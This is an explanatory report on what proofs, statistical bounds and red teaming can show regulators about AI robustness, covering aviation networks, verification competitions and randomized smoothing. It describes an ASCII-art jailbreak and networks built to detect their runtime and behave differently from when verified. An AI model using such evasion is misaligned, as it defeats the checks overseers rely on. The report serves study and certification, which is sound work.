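# Provable Robustness Guarantees and Red Teaming as Evidence for AI Regulators

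## What a robustness certificate would have to show

Adversarial robustness is the ability of an AI system to keep working as intended when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. It differs from accuracy, since an image classifier can label nearly all ordinary photographs correctly and still mislabel one that an attacker has changed too slightly for anyone to notice. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses a dangerous request in plain English may answer the same request when it is disguised. A regulator deciding whether such a system is fit for sale can ask for a mathematical proof that no attack of a defined type will work, or for a record of what happened when skilled people tried to attack it. Statistical testing falls somewhere between the two. Whether any of this evidence could support a legal certificate depends on exactly what it establishes, which is easy to overstate.

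### Attacks and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model give a wrong output. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes how researchers fooled a road sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on signs. It also cites cases in which classifiers mistook stop signs for speed limit signs, though a human driver would still recognize a stop sign with stickers on it.

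In their chatbot example, the attacker takes a request that the chatbot refuses and replaces the forbidden word with ASCII art, a picture of the word made of keyboard characters. The chatbot then supplies the harmful information. An input like this, which gets a language model to comply with a request its safeguards should block, is called a jailbreak. The original and altered requests mean the same thing but have little in common character by character. One can measure a change to an image by comparing pixel values before and after, but there is no such obvious way to measure a change to text, which makes it much harder to define the set of attacks that a proof would cover.

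Any claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states what an attacker is assumed able to do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In a typical one for images, the attacker wants any wrong label, knows everything about the network, and may shift each pixel by at most 4 steps on a scale of 255. Such full knowledge is called "white-box" access, while an attacker with "black-box" access can only send inputs and look at the outputs. The paper advises defenders to assume, as cryptographers do, that attackers know how the defence works, because such secrets leak. It also insists on a threat model because nobody can test a robustness claim without one. An attacker with unlimited powers could tamper with the model itself, so an unqualified claim of robustness is either trivially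 false or too vague to refute.

### What a certificate does in law

The most basic legal effect of a certificate is permission. Under the European Union's AI Act, once its duties for high-risk systems apply, a developer may not sell such a system or put it into service without a conformity assessment, the legal procedure for showing that a product meets a law's requirements. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) maps the several routes for this assessment, some of which leave it to the developer. A certificate can also rest on a presumption. If a developer follows a harmonised standard, a European technical standard written to match a legal requirement, the system is presumed to meet that requirement, and a critic has to show otherwise.

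*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a statistical certificate for AI systems and suggests that courts could use the certified failure rate as a benchmark for liability, much as they treat accepted levels of risk in aviation and pharmaceuticals. This would move responsibility from users, who cannot inspect the system, back to the developer. A developer who met the benchmark would presumably also have a defence.

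A robustness certificate is useful only if someone other than the developer can check it. In the European system, private assessment bodies do this for some products, under the supervision of a national accreditation authority. Levy and Perl set a good practical test: an outsider with the published sampling protocol should be able to repeat the procedure and either confirm the certificate or defeat it. A proof is easy to check if the checker can see the model's internal parameters, but companies often keep these secret. Sampling requires access only to inputs and outputs. A red-team exercise is the hardest to repeat, because a second team will have different people with different ideas.

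### Three claims that evidence can support

A proof establishes that no attack in a set S succeeds. Formal verification produces such proofs by analysing all the inputs in S together, because there are far too many to test one by one. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If an attacker may raise each number by one step, lower it by one step or leave it alone, more than 10^1,465 different images are possible. Arithmetic can cover a whole range of inputs at once. Suppose a model computes a danger score of 2x + 1, where x can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The score must lie between 1 and 3, which proves that it can never reach 4 without testing any value of x. Many neural networks consist of long chains of such sums with simple switches between them, and a program can in principle calculate ranges through the whole chain. However, the computation required grows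 steeply with the size of the network. Vassilev and colleagues list poor scalability, expense and a restricted set of supported operations as the main limits of the method.

The guarantee covers everything in S without exception and nothing outside it. It is also unusually easy to refute if it is wrong. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that one valid counterexample within the guaranteed distance contradicts the guarantee. A single counterexample does not refute an average, and a classifier with "90% robust accuracy" may be extremely weak on the inputs that are easiest to attack.

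A statistical bound establishes that failures occur with probability at most δ when inputs come from a distribution D. For a car's camera, D might be street scenes with the usual mixture of glare, scratches and sensor noise. In the scheme of Levy and Perl, a public authority would set δ and the permitted range of input variation, and a tester would then sample within that range to check whether the failure rate stays within δ. They follow aviation in treating failures as random events, and they state that their certificate does not cover malicious attack. The exclusion is needed because an attacker picks the input distribution, and Kaur (2026) notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a clean result on inputs from one distribution places no upper limit on harm under another unless some further assumption links the two.

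Red teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail as a real attacker would. A red-team record shows whether attackers with budget B succeeded, where B stands for everything they had to work with: hours, queries, skill, and access to the model's internals. A break that others can reproduce proves that the weakness exists. An unsuccessful attempt is much harder to interpret. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal", meaning that a defender has to show that no attack works, and a list of failed attacks cannot show that.

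Such a list can still provide some evidence, and Kaur gives a way to work out how much. In one illustrative case, a team breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, so if it fails to break a system, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the team instead breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of safe ones, it succeeds more often, but its failure lowers the odds by only a third. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their aim, is therefore a poor guide to how much evidence a failed attack provides. A developer could estimate how often a team breaks unsafe systems by testing the team on a model with a known weakness, but Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports having done so. Estimating how often the team breaks an acceptable system is harder still.

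### What a clean test run proves

Statisticians worked out long ago what to conclude from a series of tests in which nothing goes wrong. Let p be the true failure rate, and let a tester draw n inputs independently. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)^n. To get a 95% upper bound, find the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the same formula for small medical trials. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the formula gives roughly 3/n, which doctors call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends this rule to surgeons, who might otherwise take a short run of good operations as proof of safety. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators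 expect companies to use the rule when a trial finds no cases of a particular side effect.

With 300 clean trials the exact bound is 0.99%, so the tester can state with 95% confidence that the system fails on at most about 1% of inputs. If the true rate were higher than that, a clean run of 300 would turn up less than one time in twenty. Rarer failures demand far more work:

| True failure rate | Chance that 300 random trials all pass | Trials needed to bring that chance below 5% |
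|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.9% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.97% | about 3 million |

Kaur argues that critics of safety benchmarks have drawn too bleak a conclusion from figures like these. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough to rule out a 1% failure rate. It is far too small to rule out a 0.1% rate, because a model that fails that often would still pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time. The number of prompts needed also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay would need 915 clean results to tell a model that fails on 1% of prompts from one that fails half as often. Making the same distinction at a failure rate of 0.01% would take 92,097.

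All of this assumes independent trials, but the trials in real test sets are rarely independent. Authors tend to write prompts in families, as variations on a template. If 300 prompts come in families of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, the standard correction makes them equivalent to about 88 independent prompts, and the bound loosens from 1% to roughly 3.4%. Kaur counts a hundred probes from an expert as a single trial if the expert shapes each probe in light of the last.

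Suppose, however, that the tester has done everything right and that one input in a million makes the system fail. Three hundred random trials will almost surely miss such inputs. The tester will correctly report a failure rate below about 1%, and the system will be very reliable for ordinary users. But an attacker needs to find only one such input and can then reuse it. Even an attacker guessing at random, with ten automated queries a second, could make a million tries in about 28 hours.

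Attackers can find failures faster than they would by guessing at random. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods for fooling image classifiers using only the model's answers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) compared targeted search with random testing in simulated driving and on a simulated walking robot. Its method trains a second model to predict which starting conditions are likely to lead to failure, then tests those. It found failures with 198 times fewer samples than random testing in one setting and 3,100 times fewer in the other.

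Rare failures tend to lie within an attacker's reach for a geometrical reason. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) treats an image as a point in a space with one dimension for each of its 3,072 numbers. Random noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.1 in each dimension moves the point a distance of about 5.54. If a flat boundary separates the right answers from the wrong ones, and the model errs on a share μ of the noisy copies, the nearest error lies at a distance of −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from the original image, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For an error rate of 1% this distance is 0.23, more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy copy. An attacker can reach that error by moving the image directly toward the boundary, whereas random noise spreads its movement across all the dimensions.

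Better average performance increases the safety margin only slowly. For an error rate of one in a million, the same formula gives a distance of about 0.48, so making random errors ten thousand times rarer only roughly doubles the margin. The formula assumes flat boundaries, which real networks do not have, but the classifiers that Ford and colleagues tested came close to its prediction. For language models, Vassilev and colleagues cite a similar theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing an unwanted behaviour, there is a prompt that will trigger it.

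### How evidence goes out of date

A certificate stays on the books after the tests are over, and the evidence behind it can lose its force in three ways.

A correct proof still holds when someone invents a new attack that the threat model already allowed, because it covers every attack in S, known or not. The same attack can suddenly destroy a red-team record's value as evidence, and published cases of broken defences suggest that this often happens. Vassilev and colleagues warn that an evaluation measures weaknesses at one moment and may miss those open to people with more time, more resources or better luck. A statistical bound remains true of D, but once a new attack circulates, the inputs that reach the system may no longer resemble D.

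Attackers may also use methods outside the threat model. A proof that covers tiny changes to pixels does not cover stickers on a stop sign. Carlini and colleagues hold that such an attack does not break the defence, because the defender never claimed to stop it. That rule is fair for scientific papers but awkward for a legal certificate, because the public will read "certified robust" without the threat model attached, and the stickers can cause a crash whether or not the threat model covers them. Carlini and colleagues concede that limits on pixel changes match real threats poorly, but defend these limits as a minimum test, because a system that fails under them will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker.

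Finally, the developer may change the system. A proof covers only one set of parameters, so retraining voids it. Smaller changes matter too. Companies often compress a model to run on a phone, and Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which attackers exploited common compression methods to make the compressed model harmful while the full version appeared benign. Levy and Perl would require a new certificate after every material update. Their procedure suits this fairly well, because a tester can rerun the sampling automatically against the same δ, whereas a red team has to start again.

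Four questions apply to any evidence of robustness, whether it concerns an aircraft, an image classifier or a chatbot. What does it establish, and against which attackers? How large a system can the method cover? What would make the result out of date? What have regulators done with it?

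## Aircraft neural networks and formal verification

Large commercial aircraft carry a system that warns pilots of nearby traffic and tells them how to avoid a collision. A newer system, ACAS X, has a version for drones called ACAS Xu, which tells the drone when to turn and how sharply. Engineers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a lookup table. The table takes up more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers, so researchers trained small neural networks to reproduce it in less than three megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used an early prototype of these networks to show that a program can prove safety properties of a neural network designed for a practical task.

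The prototype consists of 45 networks with 300 neurons each. The system picks a network based on its previous advice and the time left before the two aircraft lose vertical separation. The network takes five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five options, which are a weak or strong turn to either side and "clear of conflict", meaning no turn, and the system advises the one with the lowest score.

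An engineer can in principle check every entry in a table, because the number of entries is finite. A network gives an answer for every possible combination of distance, angle and speed, including those between the table's entries. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues argue that such tests cannot prove that a network has no faults, because it may give a wrong answer between the tested points.

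### How Reluplex finds a proof or a counterexample

Each neuron in these networks adds up its weighted inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Engineers call this function a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Its graph is a straight line on either side of zero, so once a program has determined which side each neuron's sum falls on, the network reduces to linear equations.

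To prove a property, the program searches for a violation. An engineer sets limits on the inputs, for example that the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left. The engineer also sets limits on the outputs that describe a wrong response, in this case any advice other than a strong right turn. If no input within the first limits produces an output within the second, the network can never respond wrongly in that region. Otherwise, the program has found a counterexample.

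A network with one input x and two hidden neurons, which Katz and colleagues use as an illustration, is small enough to check by hand. One neuron computes max(0, x), the other computes max(0, −x), and the output y is their sum. Suppose that x can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and that y must always stay below 1.5. The verifier assumes the opposite, y ≥ 1.5, and looks for an x that fits:

- If x is zero or more, the neurons output x and 0. Then y = x, which is at most 1.
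- If x is negative, the neurons output 0 and −x. Then y = −x, which is also at most 1.

In both cases y stays below 1.5, so the property holds for every x in the range. If the limit had been 0.5, the search would have found x = 0.5 as a counterexample.

Splitting every neuron this way quickly becomes impossible, because 300 neurons have 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. Reluplex avoids most of the splits by starting with a wrong answer and repairing it. To find out whether y can reach 0.5 when x lies between 0 and 1, it first sets every value in the small network to zero. The output is then too low, so the algorithm raises it to 0.5 and raises the first neuron's output to match. That neuron now turns an input of 0 into an output of 0.5, which no ReLU can do, so the algorithm raises the neuron's input to 0.5 and x along with it. All the equations now hold, and the search ends without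 any splits.

Reluplex splits a neuron only after repairing it five times. In the ACAS Xu experiments, splitting about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle all the others.

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. Two require that the network never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead, and Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks tested. Another requires a favourable "clear of conflict" score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks, averaging 2.7 hours each, and timed out on the other four. It also found an input for which one network's advice differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already shown a discrepancy of this kind, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

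One result shows the importance of specifying the right property. The researchers had required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring option when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Reluplex found violations in 35 of the 36 networks for which it reported a result. The researchers then decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The violations were real, but the property was stricter than necessary. Specifying too weak a property is more dangerous, because a network can be proven to satisfy it and still be unsafe.

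Reluplex can also prove robustness, meaning that small changes to the inputs do not change the advice. For one situation, it took six seconds to prove this for changes of up to 0.01 in each input and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1. Each proof covers only inputs close to one chosen situation. To cover all situations at once, Reluplex must compare two copies of the network, which doubles the number of neurons. Katz and colleagues managed this only for small networks.

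If an attacker feeds the network false sensor readings within the proved region, these proofs guarantee that the network will still give the advice the property requires for those readings. But the proofs cannot show that the readings are true, so an attacker who makes a nearby aircraft look distant could get "clear of conflict" from a network that satisfies every property on the list. The properties also do not establish that a drone that follows the advice will avoid a collision, a question the researchers left for later work.

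### Why the problem is hard

Katz and colleagues also proved that checking such properties is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running it through the network, but nobody knows a method for finding counterexamples that is fast on every network. Such a method would also yield fast methods for thousands of other problems, in fields such as logic and scheduling, that have no known fast solution.

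Their argument converts a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a neural network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the player must find out whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. A single ReLU can then evaluate a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃:

clause = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

The clause equals 1 if at least one term is 1, because the ReLU then outputs 0, and it equals 0 if all three terms are 0. "Not C" is 1 − C. The sum of n clauses reaches n only if every clause is true, so a program that could always quickly determine whether the output can reach n could quickly solve any 3-SAT puzzle. A few extra neurons keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.

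NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many real networks are much easier to verify. Still, nobody can promise a regulator that a verifier will finish, and a timeout is not evidence that a network is safe or unsafe. A counterexample is easy to check because it is a short list of numbers, but a proof that none exists may be as long as the search itself, which makes it harder to check.

### What verification tools can handle in 2026

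Later tools mostly rely on the kind of range arithmetic described earlier, which engineers call bound propagation. Simple ranges are often too loose. In the two-neuron example, each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so adding the ranges shows only that y is at most 2, which does not prove the limit of 1.5. The calculation does not account for both neurons depending on the same x.

Better tools keep that connection by bounding each ReLU with straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, max(0, x) never exceeds (1 + x)/2, and max(0, −x) never exceeds (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and shows that y is at most 1, which proves the property without any splitting. If the bounds for a larger network are too loose, the tool splits a neuron or divides the input region, then recalculates the bounds for each part. This procedure, called branch and bound, suits graphics processors because they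 can work on many parts at once.

Much of the evidence on what these tools can verify comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition whose organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost. Each problem combines a network, a property and a time limit. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 edition had eleven teams and 3,373 problems in the main track (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

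The ACAS Xu networks are now easy to verify. Three tools solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, including those on which Reluplex had timed out. The French tool PyRAT needed less than three seconds per network for the property that had taken Reluplex an average of 2.7 hours. Because the exact answers are known, researchers can use these networks to check statistical estimates of failure rates.

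The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the problems in the main track. Its results varied widely between types of network:

| Type of network | Parameters per network | Average time limit | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | about 350 s | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |
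| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every problem for VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, but left more than a third of the problems unsolved for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Some of the VGG16 problems let the attacker change only one pixel, which keeps the set of possible inputs small. Transformers, the type of network used in language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The benchmark's designers had already reduced the transformers to two or three layers, and these classified only about 60% of ordinary images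 correctly.

The solve rates depend partly on how the designers chose the problems. For the transformers, they removed images that an existing method could easily verify and those on which a standard attack succeeded. An analysis of complete test sets gives a better idea of what a developer would face. It used six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify and allowed α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 images. The tool ran out of time on 5% of them.

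Timeouts also make it hard to compare two networks. On one task in that analysis, widening the network raised ordinary accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4% but lowered certified accuracy, the share of images both correctly classified and proved robust, from 66.0% to 60.3%. The share of timeouts rose from 6.6% to 14.3%. If most of the images whose checks timed out were robust, the wider network could be safer, but a regulator who looked only at certified accuracy would prefer the narrower one.

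### How a proof can be wrong

In 2026 the competition organisers recorded incorrect or unsupported answers from eight of the thirteen tools. The counts ranged from one each for α,β-CROWN and CORA to 955 for a new tool called Agate. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. Not all of these are false proofs, and much of Agate's total came from a late bug that garbled its counterexamples. A garbled counterexample does little harm because anyone can run it through the network and see that it fails.

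False proofs are harder to catch because nobody knows the right answer to most problems in advance. The organisers penalise a tool for a false proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. The vision transformer benchmark shows the weakness of this system. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while no other tool managed more than 123. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the main track. Its method may suit transformers better, but its proofs went unchallenged because no tool found a counterexample on that benchmark, and the designers had filtered out most problems known to have one.

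Agreement between tools is not always independent confirmation either. SuperSimple, a basic tool the organisers use for comparison, calculates its bounds with the same software library as α,β-CROWN, so a bug in the library could cause errors in both.

The organisers test for such errors with problems whose answers they know. For one set, the designer generated 100 3-SAT logic puzzles with known solutions and encoded each one as a neural network. SuperSimple got 14 wrong and CORA got one wrong. For another set, the designers planted counterexamples where standard attacks have trouble finding them. α,β-CROWN made its only recorded mistake on this set. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. At present, the rules require evidence only when a tool reports a violation.

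Even a verifier without bugs can prove something that doesn't hold for the network as it actually runs, because the proof usually assumes exact real numbers, whereas computers round numbers to a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the sum in brackets rounds back to 100,000,000, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Two computers can therefore run the same network and get different outputs because they add the same numbers in a different order.

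Reluplex has this problem too. Exact arithmetic would have slowed it down at least tenfold, so Katz and colleagues used rounded numbers. They measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and reset the calculation if the error exceeded one millionth. They state that these checks increase confidence in the result but do not guarantee that it is correct.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used rounding errors to attack verified networks. It considers one attacker who can choose only the inputs to a fixed network and another who can also design the network. The second attacker could make even CROWN, an earlier relative of today's winning tool, give wrong results. The paper recommends that verifiers model the rounding in both their own calculations and the deployed network, or that developers use networks that compute with whole numbers.

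In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that can detect where they are running from the order or precision of the arithmetic, and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to such networks. Some verifiers correctly account for rounding in their own calculations, but they still bound the output the network would produce with perfect precision, which can differ from its output on a particular machine. Szász and colleagues argue that closing this gap would require much more computation.

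Regulators should worry most about a dishonest supplier, who could submit a network that passes verification in the laboratory but behaves differently in the aircraft. If the supplier is honest, rounding matters mainly for inputs very close to the boundary between two answers. Verification is easier to defend in aviation than for software that runs on millions of different phones, because aviation regulators approve a specific combination of hardware and software, and a verifier could in principle model that exact computer.

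The competition has faced the same difficulty. Since 2026 a counterexample counts in full only if its input meets the stated limits exactly and a fixed reference program confirms the violation. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the organisers do not penalise a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict in borderline cases still depends on how a particular computer runs the network.

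### Where aviation's failure targets come from

Aviation regulators put numbers on acceptable risk long before neural networks. European and American rules for large aeroplanes require any system failure that would cause a catastrophe to be "extremely improbable", which official guidance defines as a probability of less than one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. This number comes from accident statistics. Serious accidents had historically occurred about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems had caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators therefore limited new designs to one serious accident from system failures per ten million flight hours. They assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an aeroplane has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided that limit equally among them.

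A failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour is too low to confirm by testing. By the rule of three, testers would need about three billion flight hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Engineers instead calculate the figure from the failure rates of parts. For example, if two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, they will both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours.

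Multiplying failure rates works for worn bearings and broken circuits, which fail independently. But if both computers run the same neural network, an attacker can fool both at once with one malicious input, and the multiplied rates no longer give the probability that both fail. Regulators deal with deliberate electronic interference under separate security rules.

Ordinary aircraft software does not fit the calculation either, because a program does not wear out, and a design error in it will produce the same fault every time the same conditions arise. The main software standard, DO-178C, therefore sets no failure rate for code. It requires stricter development and checking the worse the consequences of an error would be, and a supplement, DO-333, allows formal proofs to replace some of the tests. Regulators were therefore used to accepting proofs about software before neural networks. However,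 those methods start from written requirements that engineers can trace to particular lines of code, and engineers cannot trace a requirement to the individual weights of a trained network.

### The bearing-life project

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace, an American maker of aircraft equipment, explored how to fill this gap. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises their joint report of April 2023. They studied a neural network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last, for use by maintenance staff on the ground. The network does not control the aircraft, but a wrong estimate could delay a repair.

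The partners used formal methods and statistical techniques to examine data quality, the model's stability and robustness, and whether it behaved as intended. Stability here means that a small change in the readings should not cause a large jump in the estimate. Another natural requirement is monotonicity, which means that the estimated remaining life should not go up if the readings shift steadily towards greater wear. An engineer can state this rule without knowing the correct estimate for any particular bearing, so it is easier to specify than correctness in general.

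Collins Aerospace also gave the verification competition three networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components. Each takes as input 400 to 800 sensor readings from successive moments. Some of the properties to be checked require robustness when 2 to 16 of these readings change by 5% to 40%. Others require monotonicity for shifts of 5% to 20%, or an estimate within a stated range when the readings lie within stated ranges. In 2026 seven tools settled all 62 problems, proving 45 and finding counterexamples to 17. Current tools can easily handle networks of this size, but the networks do not always satisfy the properties an aviation company would want.

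EASA concluded that formal methods can provide evidence for several of its certification objectives, but that the tools needed to become more scalable and more widely applicable. It was particularly concerned about models with many inputs. The competition suggests that the tools still need to improve. Another of its benchmarks carrying the Collins Aerospace name uses a network with 1.8 million parameters and 1.2 million inputs. Four tools solved all six problems, but every solution was a counterexample. This shows that the tools can find faults in a network of this kind, but not that they can prove one safe.

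### What European and American regulators have done

EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, better known as Concept Paper Issue 2, contains the certification objectives. Level 1 covers AI that assists a person, and Level 2 covers AI that works with a person as part of a team. The challenges the concept paper addresses include robustness and the absence of unintended behaviour, the areas where the bearing project found formal methods useful. It treats safety assessment and information security in separate chapters, following aviation's usual division between accidents and attacks.

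The paper is not binding. EASA describes it as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance, and warns that following it does not guarantee approval. The agency can still apply parts of it to individual certification projects. It expects to specify acceptable ways of meeting the objectives as research, certification projects and industry standards progress. A developer can therefore offer a proof as part of the evidence, but has no assurance that it will be enough. The report on the bearing project likewise recommends no particular tool.

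EASA is preparing binding rules. In November 2025 it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk systems that EASA has to carry over into aviation rules. The trade news site Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply this general framework to the various branches of aviation.

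*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments on the first proposal closed in March and that the agency had not responded to them by September. In June, EASA released a new version of its concept paper, which extends to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to more advanced automation that may operate without a person present. EASA was therefore issuing guidance on systems that are harder to specify while its rules for simpler ones were still in draft.

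Many of the technical details will come from industry. EUROCAE, a European standards body, and SAE International, its American partner, have been writing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft. It will appear as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, and they planned to publish it at the end of 2026. It should give developers an agreed process for building and checking a learned component, much as DO-178C does for conventional software.

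The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) participates in the same standards work but has taken a more gradual approach to regulation. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA favours working within existing aviation rules, starting with low-risk uses and relying on industry standards where possible. No American equivalent of the AI Act requires it to write general requirements for AI. American developers therefore negotiate more of the evidence project by project. They can offer a formal proof, but they have little advance notice of how much weight the FAA will give it.

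The FAA's roadmap also distinguishes between systems that finish learning before they enter service and those that continue to learn in use. This distinction is important for formal verification because retraining a network invalidates earlier proofs about it. When the ACAS Xu developers retrain a network to remove one counterexample, they must check every other property again, because the correction may have introduced a new fault elsewhere.

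Repeating the verification now takes much less computing time for small networks. Reluplex needed about ten days of computing for its ten properties, not counting the timeouts, whereas the best tools of 2026 could check them all in a few hours at most. Engineers can also reuse the list of properties, which is often the hardest part to write. Results for larger networks are less predictable, because a small change in the weights can leave the tool unable to settle a property that it previously proved in minutes. A network that kept learning in flight would need a new proof after every update.

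## An image classifier certified by randomized smoothing

Exact verification can settle questions about small aircraft networks, but in 2019 it did not scale to networks large enough to classify everyday photographs. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) avoided this problem by measuring how a network responds to random noise instead of analysing its internal arithmetic. They tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For 49% of the test images, their classifier gave the right label with a guarantee that no change below a stated size would alter it. Other researchers had already applied the same idea to ImageNet, but their guarantees were weaker than the method allows.

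### How the vote works

Randomized smoothing adds a voting procedure to an ordinary network. To label a photograph, a program makes many copies of it, adds independent random noise to every colour value of every pixel in each copy, and runs each copy through the network. It then returns the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1.

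The certificate applies to the network and the vote together. If a company obtained a certificate and then shipped the network without the vote to save computing time, the product would be uncertified.

Certifying a photograph takes four steps:

1. The program runs 100 noisy copies and takes the most common label as its candidate.
2. It runs 100,000 fresh copies and counts how many get the candidate label. Fresh copies are necessary because the candidate won the first round, perhaps partly by luck.
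3. From this count it calculates a lower bound on p_A, the probability that a noisy copy gets the candidate label. The chance that the bound is too high is at most 0.1%.
4. If the bound is above one half, the program returns the label and a certified radius. Otherwise it abstains.

The radius comes from this formula:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here p_B is the probability of the second most common label, and Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse normal distribution function. Suppose that σ is 0.5, that 99% of noisy copies get the winning label and that the other 1% all get the same wrong label. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. In practice the program has to estimate the probabilities from a sample. If 99,000 of 100,000 copies get the winning label, the lower bound on p_A is about 98.9%, and the radius drops to just under 1.15. With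 a winning share of 80%, the radius would be only 0.42.

### Why the radius holds

The noisy copies form a cloud of points around the original photograph. When an attacker alters the photograph, the cloud moves with it. If the move is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote cannot change much.

To find out how much it can change, Cohen and colleagues looked for the most fragile network that would produce the same vote. In the example, 1% of the cloud gets the wrong label. They proved that the attacker benefits most if that 1% lies entirely in the direction of the move, behind a flat boundary at right angles to it, because the move then carries as many copies as possible across the boundary. Their argument resembles the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result about the best way to tell two distributions apart.

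In this worst case, the boundary is 1.16 away from the photograph. If the attacker moves the photograph by 0.5, at least 91% of the copies still get the original label, and at least 63% do after a move of 1.0. The share can fall to one half only when the move reaches 1.16.

With two labels, this is the same formula that Ford and colleagues used to estimate the distance to the nearest error, assuming a flat boundary. For a smoothed classifier, a flat boundary is the worst case, so the formula gives a guaranteed minimum distance whatever the shape of the real boundary.

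The theorem holds for any network, whatever its size or design. An outside checker can submit noisy images and count the labels the network returns, without seeing its parameters.

### What the sampling adds

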